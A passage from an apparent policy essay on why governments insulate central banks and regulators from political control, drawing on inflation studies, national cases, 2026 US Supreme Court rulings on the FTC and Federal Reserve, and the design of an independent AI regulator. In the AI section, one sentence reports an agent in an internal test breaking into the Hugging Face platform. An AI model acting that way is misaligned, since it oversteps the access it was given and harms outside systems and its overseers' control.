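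The average independence score in advanced economies rose from 0.48 in the 1970s to 0.77 in 2018–2023. On these estimates, the increase would have lowered their inflation by about 2 points. Their inflation fell by much more than that between the 1970s and the 2010s, so independence can explain only part of the decline.

Even this may overstate the effect of independence. When Athanasopoulos and colleagues leave out years with inflation above 50%, their long-run estimate for all countries together falls by more than half. A weaker form of Posen's objection also still holds, because attitudes can change. If ten years of high inflation turn voters against it, the government may both reform the central bank and borrow less, and the reform may then get credit for the effects of both.

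To reduce this problem, Athanasopoulos and colleagues also predicted each country's independence from its own past score, its neighbours' scores and whether it had recently had a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. They then used only the predicted part of the score. The estimated effects for developing countries were even larger. However, IMF programmes usually require other measures that reduce inflation, so the method doesn't fully isolate the effect of the law.

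All these studies measure independence by scoring the law. In an IMF working paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) instead studied what happens when governments replace central bank governors for political reasons. They examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. After reading press reports on each doubtful case, they judged 38% of the changes to be politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. One example is the departure of India's governor in 2016, after weeks of public attacks on him.

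After a politically motivated change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Growth also rose for a while, much as a government tempted by surprise inflation would hope. Forecasters reacted more strongly to unexpected inflation under political appointees. When inflation was one percentage point higher than they had predicted, they raised their forecasts for the next year by 0.79 points, compared with 0.36 under other governors.

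Expectations of inflation five years ahead are a better test of whether people still trust the central bank. These rose by about 1 percentage point within two years, compared with similar countries, if the new political appointee was "unorthodox", for example willing to help finance the government. They hardly changed if the appointee was orthodox. This fits Rogoff's argument that people's expectations depend on what the central banker wants. But only 18 of the changes of governor brought in an unorthodox political appointee. Bolhuis and colleagues also judged orthodoxy from press coverage of each governor's whole term, so some governors may have been labelled unorthodox because inflation rose while they were in charge.

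The IMF study also found almost no correlation between the legal independence of a country's central bank and how often the country changed governors for political reasons. This is consistent with the Bocconi University paper by Athanasopoulos and colleagues, because an independence law can lower inflation in the country that adopts it even if such laws poorly predict which governments leave their central banks alone.

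Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, by a few percentage points in rich countries and more elsewhere. This makes credible commitment a more natural explanation for why governments chose it, although they could have believed it worked even if it had no effect. The effect does not show that credible commitment was their reason.

### Did governments that expected to lose act first?

In a 1991 article, the political scientist John Goodman argued that politicians normally want control over monetary policy, but give it up to constrain their successors "when they expect a short tenure of office". Suppose a conservative government expects to lose to a party that would pay for new programmes by borrowing from the central bank. If it bans the bank from lending to the government before leaving office, the new government will have to raise taxes or borrow from private investors.

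In *The Same, But Different*, Gilardi (2007) tested this idea in the seventeen European countries where he had studied regulators. He measured central bank independence before the Maastricht Treaty made it a condition for joining the euro. In countries with higher replacement risk, regulators were more independent but central banks were less so.

One sentence in his results section reverses the finding for central banks, almost certainly by mistake. In the next sentence he calls the result puzzling because it conflicts with Goodman's argument, and he gives the negative relationship in both the introduction and the conclusion. The countries with the lowest and highest replacement risk also fit a negative relationship. Austria had the lowest risk and a fairly independent central bank, while France had the highest risk and a central bank that took orders from the government until the 1990s.

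This result fits neither explanation well, since both generally predict more insulation where replacement risk is higher. Gilardi considered whether the real division might be between fields where credibility matters a great deal, such as money and utilities, and all others, but utility regulators did not follow the same pattern as central banks.

However, the comparison has serious limits. It covers only seventeen countries, and it compares replacement risk between 1960 and 2000 with laws that were often much older. Germany's central bank law dates from 1957 and Switzerland's central bank opened in 1907, so neither country's politicians could have been responding to the risk Gilardi measured. Independence may also have affected replacement risk, since in Dziuda and Pflueger's model a strict central bank helps incumbents stay in office. Gilardi also cites a conflicting study, which found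 that central banks were more independent where party control was less stable.

Romelli avoids some of these problems by looking at when governments changed their laws. Between 1972 and 2017, the 155 countries in his data changed their central bank legislation 2,490 times, but only 286 of these changes affected his independence score. He estimated how much a country's score changed in a given year under different circumstances, holding other conditions constant.

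| Circumstance | Average extra change in the score that year |
|---|---|
| The country will join a monetary union within five years | +0.042 |
| The country has just become a democracy | +0.029 |
| The cabinet changes, advanced economies only | +0.013 (weak evidence) |
| Inflation was above 20% in the last two years | +0.005 |
| The country began an IMF programme in the last two years | +0.004 |
| The cabinet changes, all countries | +0.004 (could be zero) |

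Most of these numbers look small because they are averages that include many years in which nothing happened. If an IMF programme led one country in fifty to raise its score by 0.2 in a given year, the table would show 0.004. Joining a monetary union had by far the largest effect, about 0.21 over five years, mostly from countries preparing for the euro. As with telecommunications regulators, these countries' laws are evidence of why governments signed a treaty, and only indirectly of what each government wanted for its own central bank.

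The result for inflation gives some support to the credible commitment explanation, since governments seem to have given up control after the harm from keeping it became obvious. Romelli also found that developing countries raised their scores more after opening their economies to trade and foreign capital, which is when foreign investors' opinions would start to matter. But high inflation could also have turned voters or bankers against it, as in Posen's account.

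The results for changes of cabinet are a poor test of Goodman's claim, which is about governments that expect to leave soon. Romelli counts a change of cabinet when a country gets a new president or prime minister, or replaces at least half its ministers, in the year of the reform, so the reform could have come from either the outgoing or the incoming government. Romelli's own example is Britain in 1997, where the new government acted within days.

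The effect of becoming a democracy is just as ambiguous. Romelli suggests that an independent central bank is part of moving towards full democracy. New democracies might want to reassure foreign lenders, or a departing dictatorship might want to limit what elected politicians could do. Telling these motives apart requires looking at individual decisions.

### Chile, New Zealand and Britain

Three governments in very different positions gave their central banks independence within eight years.

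| | Chile | New Zealand | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Law of October 1989 | Act of December 1989 | Announcement of 6 May 1997, Act of 1998 |
| Government's prospects | Certain to leave office in March 1990 | Far behind in the polls, lost heavily in October 1990 | Had just won a majority of 179 seats |
| Who sets the inflation target? | The central bank | The minister and the governor, in a published agreement | The Treasury |
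| Can the government override the bank? | It can only delay a decision briefly | Yes, by a public order lasting up to a year | Yes, in extreme economic circumstances |
| Main rivals | Negotiated over the first board | Supported the Act | Opposed the change until 2000 |

Chile's dictatorship under Augusto Pinochet put an autonomous central bank into its 1980 constitution, but the provision needed a further law to take effect, and the regime did not pass one for nine years. During most of that time it expected to govern until 1997. In October 1988, voters rejected another eight-year term for Pinochet. The regime passed the law a year later, two months before the election that brought its opponents to power.

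The regime had as much reason in 1982 as in 1989 to convince people that it would control inflation. The main change was in who would govern next. The law gave the five board members ten-year terms, staggered so that one seat would normally fall vacant every two years. It also barred the bank from lending to the government, in line with the constitution. The political scientist Delia Boylan called the reform a "preemptive strike" in a 1998 article. This seems right, since a government about to leave office could hardly be binding itself.

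Investors may still have welcomed the law, since they could see who was about to take over. The opposition objected to a board chosen entirely by Pinochet's government, and the two sides eventually chose two members each and agreed on a fifth, Andrés Bianchi, to lead it. Chile is the clearest of the three cases for political uncertainty, but the final arrangement also resembles the compromise between rivals in Strausz's model.

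New Zealand's law was passed at a similar point, but the government began work on it when its prospects were much better. Roger Douglas, Labour's finance minister, asked in 1986 for advice on giving the Reserve Bank more autonomy, before Labour won a second term in 1987. Labour was well behind in the polls when it passed the Reserve Bank Act in December 1989, and the National Party defeated it ten months later.

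The Act was also a weak way to constrain the National Party. New Zealand's parliament has one chamber, so a new majority could have repealed the Act with a single bill. The National Party supported the Act, kept it after winning the election, and gave the bank one more year to reach its target. This is easier to understand if both parties thought they would face the same temptation. Inflation had been above 10% for much of the previous fifteen years, under governments of both parties.

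Douglas had a particular politician in mind, Robert Muldoon, the National prime minister who had also been his own finance minister until 1984 and had kept tight personal control over economic policy. People often describe the reform as an attempt to make monetary policy "Muldoon-proof". But the Act would also have constrained a future Labour minister who behaved like Muldoon, and by 1989 Labour was deeply divided over Douglas's reforms. New Zealand therefore fits credible commitment better than the Act's date suggests, although fear of successors from either party was part of the motive.

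The design of the Act supports the same conclusion. The government could tell the bank to pursue another goal for up to a year, but it had to do so publicly. This is close to the costly override that Susanne Lohmann proposed three years later.

Four days after Labour took office, Gordon Brown announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. He called it the "most radical internal reform" to the Bank since 1694 (quoted in Romelli). His adviser Ed Balls had argued for independence in a 1992 pamphlet, and Brown had worked on the plan before the election. But Labour had a large lead in the polls throughout that period, so its leaders had little reason to prepare for an early defeat.

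Labour did need to convince investors. It had been out of power for eighteen years, and its previous government had needed a loan from the IMF in 1976. Brown said on 6 May that the government had to remove the suspicion that party politics influenced interest rates. Investors seem to have believed him. The difference between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, fell by about half a percentage point within weeks. This is what the credible commitment explanation predicts, and it resembles what Gilardi found for left-wing governments that opened utility markets.

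However, strong governments do not always choose to make their central banks independent. In 1988, when the Conservatives had a majority of about a hundred seats, their chancellor Nigel Lawson proposed independence for the Bank of England. Margaret Thatcher refused, partly because she thought it would look like an admission of failure. Credible commitment can explain why she refused independence and Labour later granted it if investors trusted the Conservatives more than they later trusted Labour, but it would be hard to show that this was why Thatcher refused.

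Labour may also have wanted to avoid blame. Many British homeowners had mortgages whose payments rose and fell with the Bank's interest rate. Brown raised the rate himself on the day of his announcement, and the Bank raised it four more times that year. A new government that expected several increases had a reason to let the Bank make them. Either motive, reassuring investors or avoiding blame, would explain the announcement, and Brown could have had both.

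The three laws differ in how much control they left to ministers. Pinochet's government, which was about to leave office, gave ministers almost no power over the bank's decisions. Brown, who expected to work with the Bank for years, kept the power to set its target. A government that mainly wants to constrain its successors has no reason to leave them such powers, but one that expects to govern under the law may want to keep some, if investors still find its promise credible. The terms of a law may therefore be better evidence of its purpose than the date it was passed, though three cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

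### Independence as a sign of respectability

Governments might also have copied central bank independence because it conferred legitimacy, as the political scientist Kathleen McNamara argued in a 2002 article, *Rational Fictions*. She thought the evidence that independence lowers inflation was too weak to explain why so many countries adopted it. International organisations recommended it, and officials in many countries had learned the same economics. Independence also made interest rate decisions look technical, even though they benefit some groups at the expense of others.

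Romelli found some evidence of copying among developing countries. If two of them have the same score, but one is at its region's average and the other is 0.2 below its own region's, the second would be expected to raise its score by about 0.016 more in a year. He found no such effect in advanced economies.

McNamara's argument might also explain why some governments passed independence laws and then ignored their purpose. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, found that appointments of governors had become more politically motivated since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to keep politicians out. One would expect this of governments that wanted a reputation for central bank independence without giving up control.

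But the same behaviour fits the political uncertainty explanation. If a governor will be hard to dismiss, a government has more reason to choose an ally, who may still be in office after the next election. There may also be a simpler connection between appointments and laws. In a model by Baerg, Gray and Willisch, politicians consider a nominee's political ambitions when deciding how much independence to grant, and they give more to technocrats than to nominees with political experience.

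Defenders of credible commitment can reply that copying and credibility are hard to separate, because a government may copy its neighbours in order to be credible to investors. Foreign investors choose between countries, so a government whose neighbours have all made their central banks independent may have to pay more to borrow until it does the same. Romelli cites a study by Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks, which found that competition for international capital made reforms more likely.

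As with regulators, copying cannot explain the countries that acted first. When New Zealand reformed its central bank in 1989, few countries had done anything similar, and the reform later became a model for others. Gilardi gives a more limited defence of the credibility approach in a note that lists McNamara among the approach's critics. He points out that it has helped explain which regulators are independent. That is a fair reason to keep using the approach, but it does not show that credibility explains why central banks were made independent.

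The evidence on inflation has also become stronger since McNamara wrote. More than half of the reforms in developing countries between 1972 and 2023 took place after 2009, when independence was already the norm. Athanasopoulos and colleagues found larger reductions in inflation in developing countries than in advanced ones, which one would not expect if governments had adopted these laws mainly for show. Other reforms made at the same time may explain some of this.

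McNamara's explanation is still consistent with investors caring about independence. British bond yields may have responded in 1997 because investors had good reason to expect the Bank to keep inflation lower than ministers had. But they had also learned to regard an independent central bank as a sign of sound policy. If enough of them believed this, a government could gain by making its central bank independent, whether or not the belief was true.

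## Whether insulation holds when a government wants control back

Both explanations assume that an insulated agency stays insulated. But a government that can break a promise about inflation may also be able to repeal the law that made its central bank independent. A party that wants to undo its rivals' policy may begin by replacing the agency's leaders.

### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

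The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection in a 1995 article, *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*. Some economists had proposed a contract under which the government would pay a central banker less when inflation was higher. McCallum pointed out that the government would have to enforce the contract, and that the temptation to create inflation would also give it a reason not to enforce it. In his view, delegation relocates time inconsistency without removing it. Levine and colleagues raised the same doubt about Rogoff's conservative banker.

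The usual reply is that taking back control is slower, more visible and harder than breaking a promise. A finance minister who controls interest rates can cut them in an afternoon. The government normally has to pass a law to take that power back from an independent central bank, and this takes months and gives opponents and lenders time to react.

This delay strongly protects an independent central bank because the government gains from inflation only if it surprises people. In the earlier numerical example, a government with a conservative banker could raise its payoff from −0.5 to 4 by suddenly switching from 1% inflation to 4%. But if it first spends a year publicly repealing the bank's independence, employers and workers will start to agree wages expecting 4% inflation. By the time the government controls interest rates, 4% inflation surprises nobody and the payoff is −8. A government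 that foresees this does better to keep the bank independent.

Delay gives much less protection to investors with sunk costs. An electricity company can't withdraw its network while parliament debates a bill. If a government needs two years to abolish the regulator, customers still get their price cut, two years late. A party that wants to undo its rivals' policy doesn't need surprise either. Two years of delay would use up half of a four-year term, but a party that expected to govern for longer could wait.

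Taking back control is also politically easier when few people are paying attention. Most of the French authorities that Elgie and McMenamin studied hardly ever appeared in *Le Monde*, so a government could probably weaken one without much protest. A government may not even need to change the law. Bolhuis and colleagues found that politically motivated changes of central bank governor were about as common where the law gave the bank more independence as where it gave less.

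### Whether veto players protect an agency or replace it

If a government has to change the law to regain control, the number of veto players should matter, but scholars disagree about whether veto players make insulated agencies more useful or less.

Researchers on central banks tend to see veto players as a precondition for binding delegation. Peter Moser argued in a 1999 article that a promise of independence is believable where at least two bodies with different preferences must agree to change the law, because one of them will usually block a repeal. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found in 2003 that delegating to a central bank did more for credibility in countries with several veto players, especially if those players disagreed strongly. Governments in these countries also replaced central bank governors for political reasons less often. Susanne Lohmann argued similarly in 1998 that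 although the Bundesbank's independence rested on an ordinary law, Germany's federal system gave the state governments some power to defend it.

Researchers who study regulation often see veto players as a substitute for an independent agency. In a 1994 article, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller argued that a country with many veto players can reassure investors by writing price rules into a statute, since no single party can change them. Britain could not do this, because one party usually controls parliament. It instead put the main price rules into each company's licence, which the regulator could change only with the company's consent or after an inquiry by the competition authority.

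Gilardi's results support each group of researchers in its own field. Among the seventeen countries he studied, those with more veto players had less independent regulators but more independent central banks. Germany and Switzerland both have many veto players, and both fit this pattern.

Perhaps this is because some policies are easier to write into law than others. A legislature can fix a formula for electricity prices for several years, and veto players will protect the formula. It can't sensibly fix an interest rate in a statute, because the right rate changes with the economy. So in monetary policy, veto players can protect little besides the decision to delegate. This would explain both of Gilardi's results, although seventeen countries are too few to test it properly.

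Insulation can also hold in countries with few veto players, such as New Zealand and Britain, where central banks stayed independent through changes of government. Agreement between the main parties seems to have protected these banks. New Zealand's National Party and Britain's Conservatives had both accepted the reform before they returned to office.

Veto players can even make an agency easier to destroy if its legal authority has an end date. Chief Justice John Roberts describes an example in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Reserve. In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States, a forerunner of the Fed. The president appointed only five of its 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the rest. In 1832 Congress passed a bill to extend the charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the charter expired in 1836. Because the charter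 had an end date, Jackson only had to block its extension. To end a permanent charter, he would have had to persuade Congress to repeal it, and Congress had just voted to keep the bank.

### How long insulated agencies last

Insulated agencies seem to last longer than others, at least in the United States, as Lewis found in a 2004 article. He saw this as a growing problem for presidents, because the agencies they can control disappear faster than the ones they can't.

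Part of the difference in survival may have causes other than insulation. Many ordinary agencies exist only by order of a president or department head, and a successor can abolish them the same way. A coalition strong enough to win an insulated agency may also be strong enough to defend it later. An agency can also survive without keeping its insulation, and in data like Lewis's it still counts as a survivor after its members have lost their protection from dismissal.

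This has now happened to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Roosevelt fired a commissioner without citing any of these grounds, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Humphrey's Executor*. Courts then used the decision to uphold similar protection at other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

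### The ruling on the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter. He did not allege any fault, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to fire them, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

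Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. He relied partly on the first Congress, which accepted in 1789 that presidents could dismiss the heads of departments. In 1935 the Court had made an exception for the FTC because it thought the commission only assisted Congress and the courts. Roberts replied that the commission makes binding rules, enforces about 80 statutes and sues companies for large penalties, and that all of this is executive work.

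Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision when it designed later agencies. Roberts answered that insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics, and often just makes it more responsive to Congress. Lewis's evidence on divided government gives this claim some support.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution lets Congress limit the reasons for which a president may dismiss commissioners, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted such limits since 1935. She thought some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise and "not only on who is in office".

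Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about what would follow. He asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto a bill to take it back, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

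Gorsuch's point is a problem for Moe's account, in which veto players help a winning coalition by making its agency's statute hard to repeal. The FTC's statute has been as hard to repeal as Moe would have expected, but the president has now gained control of the commission without changing it. The veto players now protect the commission's powers while he controls it. A coalition that gave an agency wide powers because it was independent may therefore have given those powers to its opponents.

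In its ruling, the Supreme Court did not decide whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from dismissal. It also did not define the limits of executive power, so Congress may still be able to create independent bodies that only investigate and report to it. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the justices had struck out the protection and left the rest of the agency's statute in place, but they did not have to decide whether to do the same for the FTC.

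Some agencies had been independent only by custom. Gorsuch noted that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, have no statutory protection from removal, but that people had generally treated them as protected. That custom may now be hard to defend, since Congress could not give most of these officials that protection.

### The ruling on the Federal Reserve

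On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could remain a governor of the Federal Reserve while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, accusing her of making false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the Board. She denied the allegation, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook's term runs to 2038.

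The government did not dispute that Congress could protect the Fed's governors. It argued that courts could not review the president's judgement of what counted as cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected both arguments because they would have let a president dismiss governors almost at will. He wrote that cause must meet "a substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

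He also held that a president must explain the evidence to a governor and allow a reply before dismissing them. Trump's social media post saying that Cook must resign did not meet this requirement. A court may also keep a governor in office while it considers the case. Otherwise a president could remove a governor unlawfully and benefit from their absence for years before losing in court.

These requirements are close to the standard reply to McCallum, since they make dismissal slower and more visible, though still possible. The governor's response can be brief and in writing, and the president still decides afterwards. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations against Cook would justify dismissing her, and it left Trump free to try again. He said his administration would "take appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme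 Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

Justice Clarence Thomas would have let Trump dismiss Cook. He argued that the Board makes rules and punishes banks, so its members use executive power and the president may fire them at will. He also thought that apparent mortgage fraud was sufficient cause and that the statute did not require a hearing. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented separately. They objected, among other things, to deciding so much so early in the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, noted that only Thomas had called the governors' protection unconstitutional. The Fed's legal position may therefore be safer than the 5–4 vote suggests.

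### History or credibility

The two rulings can be reconciled if the Fed is an exception, either because American central banks have a long history of independence or because monetary policy works badly when people think politicians control it. The reason matters for other agencies, since many could make the second argument but very few could make the first.

Much of Roberts's opinion in the Supreme Court's Fed case reads like the credible commitment explanation. During the Revolutionary War, Congress had printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving somebody else the power to create money. He quoted Alexander Hamilton, who wanted private directors for the First Bank of the United States so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Hamilton also feared that mere suspicion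 of political control would ruin the bank's credit. Roberts concluded from this that the Fed needs to appear independent as well as be so, which was one of his reasons for setting a high standard for cause.

Jackson made the economic argument more directly in a separate opinion. She wrote that politicians have reason to favour short-term growth over stable prices, and that letting Trump remove Cook would have signalled that the Fed was vulnerable to pressure. Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy.

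Still, the legal exception for the Fed seems to rest on history. In the FTC case, Roberts described the Fed as a possible exception to the extent that it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks. Kavanaugh wrote that this tradition mattered most for constitutional purposes. Roberts added in a footnote that the Supreme Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

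If credibility were the test, other agencies would have a good claim to insulation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, regulates the rates of interstate gas pipelines, whose owners have large sunk costs and good reason to fear that a government will cut their prices. But its defenders have no eighteenth-century precedent to cite, and neither ruling gives them much reason to think the economic argument would be enough.

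Thomas also attacked the historical argument. He wrote that the First and Second Banks were corporations that provided banking services to the government and had no official power to set monetary policy or regulate other banks. Roberts replied that the early banks did influence the wider economy, and that the Fed only has to be consistent with the principle behind them. Thomas seems right that the modern Board is very different from those banks. If so, the justices probably relied on the economic argument more than they admitted, and used history to keep the exception narrow. A new agency, including one for AI, could fall outside the exception even if it had a strong need for credibility.

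### How durable insulation has to be

Insulation may be worth having even if it might fail. In the earlier model of a party deciding whether to insulate an agency, the protection always held. Here it survives a hostile successor with probability q. As before, p is the party's chance of holding office, s is the harm its rival's policy would do, and c is the control and effectiveness lost through insulation.

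When the party is in office, insulation costs it c. When it is out of office, it gets 1 − c instead of −s if the insulation survives, which is a gain of 1 + s − c. If the insulation fails, it gains nothing. Insulation therefore pays when

(1 − p) × q × (1 + s − c) > p × c

If p = 0.5, s = 1 and c = 0.6, the left side is 0.7 × q and the right side is 0.3, so q must exceed about 0.43. The table gives the party's break-even value of q, again with c = 0.6.

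| Chance of holding office | Moderate rival (s = 1) | Feared rival (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 80% | Never worthwhile | 0.44 |
| 90% | Never worthwhile | 1.00 |

A party with a 50% chance of holding office should insulate an agency against a feared rival even if the protection has only a 12.5% chance of surviving. This may explain why coalitions create protections that a determined successor could probably break.

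However, a feared rival is also likely to try harder to break the insulation. Suppose insulation survives a moderate rival with probability 0.9 but a feared one with probability 0.2. If p = 0.5, the party's net gain from insulation is smaller against the feared rival (0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24) than against the moderate one (0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33).

If Gorsuch's worry is right, the insulation has to be even more durable. The inequality assumes that failed insulation leaves the party no worse off than if it had never insulated the agency. But if the party gave the agency extra powers because it expected the insulation to hold, a rival who takes control can use them to do more harm. Suppose the rival's policy is worth −2 to the party after insulation fails, instead of −1. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.6, q would have to exceed about 0.67 instead of 0.43.

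Under the credible commitment explanation, investors make a similar calculation. In the earlier example, an electricity company spends 100 on a network that reduces its running costs to 150, and the regulator promises a price of 250. If the promise holds only with probability q, the company needs a promised price of at least 150 + 100/q to expect to recover its 100. With a q of 0.8, that is 275, which is still less than the 300 that customers would pay without the network. With a q of 0.5, it is 350. Few governments could defend a promise to charge customers more than before, and they would be even more tempted to break it.

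McCallum doubted that an agency makes a promise any safer. To answer him, his critics need only show that it does, even if the government can still take back control. If the government's own promise would hold with a probability of 0.5, and a regulator raises this to 0.8, the regulator makes the investment possible despite the remaining one-in-five chance that the government will break the promise.

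## Which explanation fits a body that restrains AI

A government that forbids unsafe AI systems faces the same problem as one that promises never to build dams on a flood plain. The ban works only if developers believe, before they build anything, that the government will enforce it. Once an unsafe system exists, enforcing the ban may hurt the government more than giving in.

### A ban that developers expect to fail

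A simple hypothetical game illustrates the problem. A state announces that it will refuse to approve unsafe systems. A developer decides whether to build one, and if it does, the state decides whether to approve it. The state's payoff is −5 if it refuses, because it loses jobs and tax revenue and a foreign competitor may pull ahead, and −2 if it approves, based on its own estimate of the harm the system may do.

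| What developers expect | What they do | What the state does | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban will hold | Build nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| The state will give in | Build | Approves | 2 |
| The state will give in | Build | Refuses anyway | 5 |

Once the system exists, the state approves it. Developers foresee this and build it, so the state loses 2 when it could have lost nothing. If a regulator were certain to refuse approval, developers would not build the system, so the state would avoid the loss and the regulator would never have to refuse anything in this game. Like Rogoff's central banker, this regulator must have different preferences from the government. A regulator that would lose 8 on the same scale by approving an unsafe system would prefer to refuse, but ministers must also be unable to overrule its decision.

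The argument holds only if ministers expect to lose more by refusing a system than by approving it. If they expected a loss of 20 from approval, they would refuse without an agency. The case for commitment is therefore weakest for systems that everybody expects to be disastrous. It applies to systems whose danger seems smaller to ministers than the loss of an industry.

A regulator that may or may not refuse approval can make things worse. Suppose a system costs the developer 4 to build and earns 10 if approved. The developer builds it if its expected earnings are above 4.

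| Chance that a refusal holds | Developer's expected earnings | Does it build? | Expected cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Yes | 2.0 |
| 30% | 7 | Yes | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5 | Yes | 3.5 |
| 70% | 3 | No | 0.0 |

If the regulator has a 50% chance of refusing approval, the developer builds anyway and the state sometimes bears the higher cost of refusing. The regulator helps only if that chance is above 60%, or above 96% if an approved system would earn 100 instead of 10. Companies that expect enormous profits from AI would therefore ignore a regulator whose protections were only quite good.

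### Who has to believe the promise

Developers are the obvious audience for a credible commitment, since they spend heavily before they know what a government will allow. But in 2026 they mostly wanted a different promise. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed its competitor OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

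Both companies called the government's moves excessive. According to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, which would give the companies more certainty. The companies wanted assurance that they could sell a system if it met an agreed standard.

This is the same problem the electricity company faced. The solution there was a regulator who favours the company, but a ban needs a regulator who cares more about accidents than the government does. A government acting on the credible commitment explanation could therefore insulate an AI regulator without making it any stricter. One agency might keep both the promise to companies and the promise to enforce a ban if it had a clear standard, approved everything that met it and refused everything else.

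Foreign governments are another possible audience. A state might restrain its own developers if it believed that its rival was doing the same, and an insulated agency in the rival country could make the rival's restraint more believable. The state would also want to know whether that agency could refuse the rival government's own projects. However, a domestic agency can't bind anyone abroad. If a foreign developer goes ahead, the state loses more than 5 by refusing, and its refusal may prevent less harm because a similar system will exist anyway.

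Something like this happened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Eastland and Cook report that officials then worked faster to give the industry more clarity. An insulated agency could have ignored this pressure, but whether it should have depends on how much harm it could still have prevented.

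The public cares about AI, but it's less clear what people would do differently if they believed a ban would hold. In one exit poll after the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centres. But Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes these measures mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so a more credible ban on unsafe systems would probably not have changed those votes.

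### Telling a broken promise from a changed judgement

When a government gives up on keeping inflation low, everyone can see the inflation rate rise, but AI safety has no comparable measure. The researcher Sayash Kapoor says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) behave, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way.

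Legislators have therefore turned to things they can measure. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10^25 computing operations until the government has a review process. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders could check these figures fairly easily, but they measure a system's size and commercial success and are a weak guide to how dangerous it is.

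The second bill also shows a weakness in the game, which assumes that a system does no harm before approval. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was using an unreleased model in an internal test, but the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If systems can do damage during testing, a restraint body may need to act before or during training.

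Without an agreed measure, it is also hard to tell whether a government that relents has given in to temptation. Under the restrictions of June 2026, the government refused and then approved within weeks, as it would in the game if it gave in. But Eastland and Cook report that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its model. Officials may have been satisfied with the changes, decided that they had overreacted, or given in. The negotiations were informal, so developers elsewhere could not easily learn why the government had relented.

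Because of this ambiguity, a government can break its promise and call the decision a response to new evidence, and a strict regulator who approves a safe system may look weak. But no one would want a regulator who refused approval regardless of the evidence. Lohmann's costly override is attractive here because it lets ministers respond to new facts but makes them explain themselves in public.

### Promises that softened

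Two changes in 2026 are better evidence that promises about AI become harder to keep as time passes. In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, though rivals had not replaced the company's leaders. A pledge to pause requires little sacrifice while the dangerous model is years away, and much more once competitors are close to building one. Anthropic is a company, so its decision isn't direct evidence about governments, but it faced the same change in incentives that a government would.

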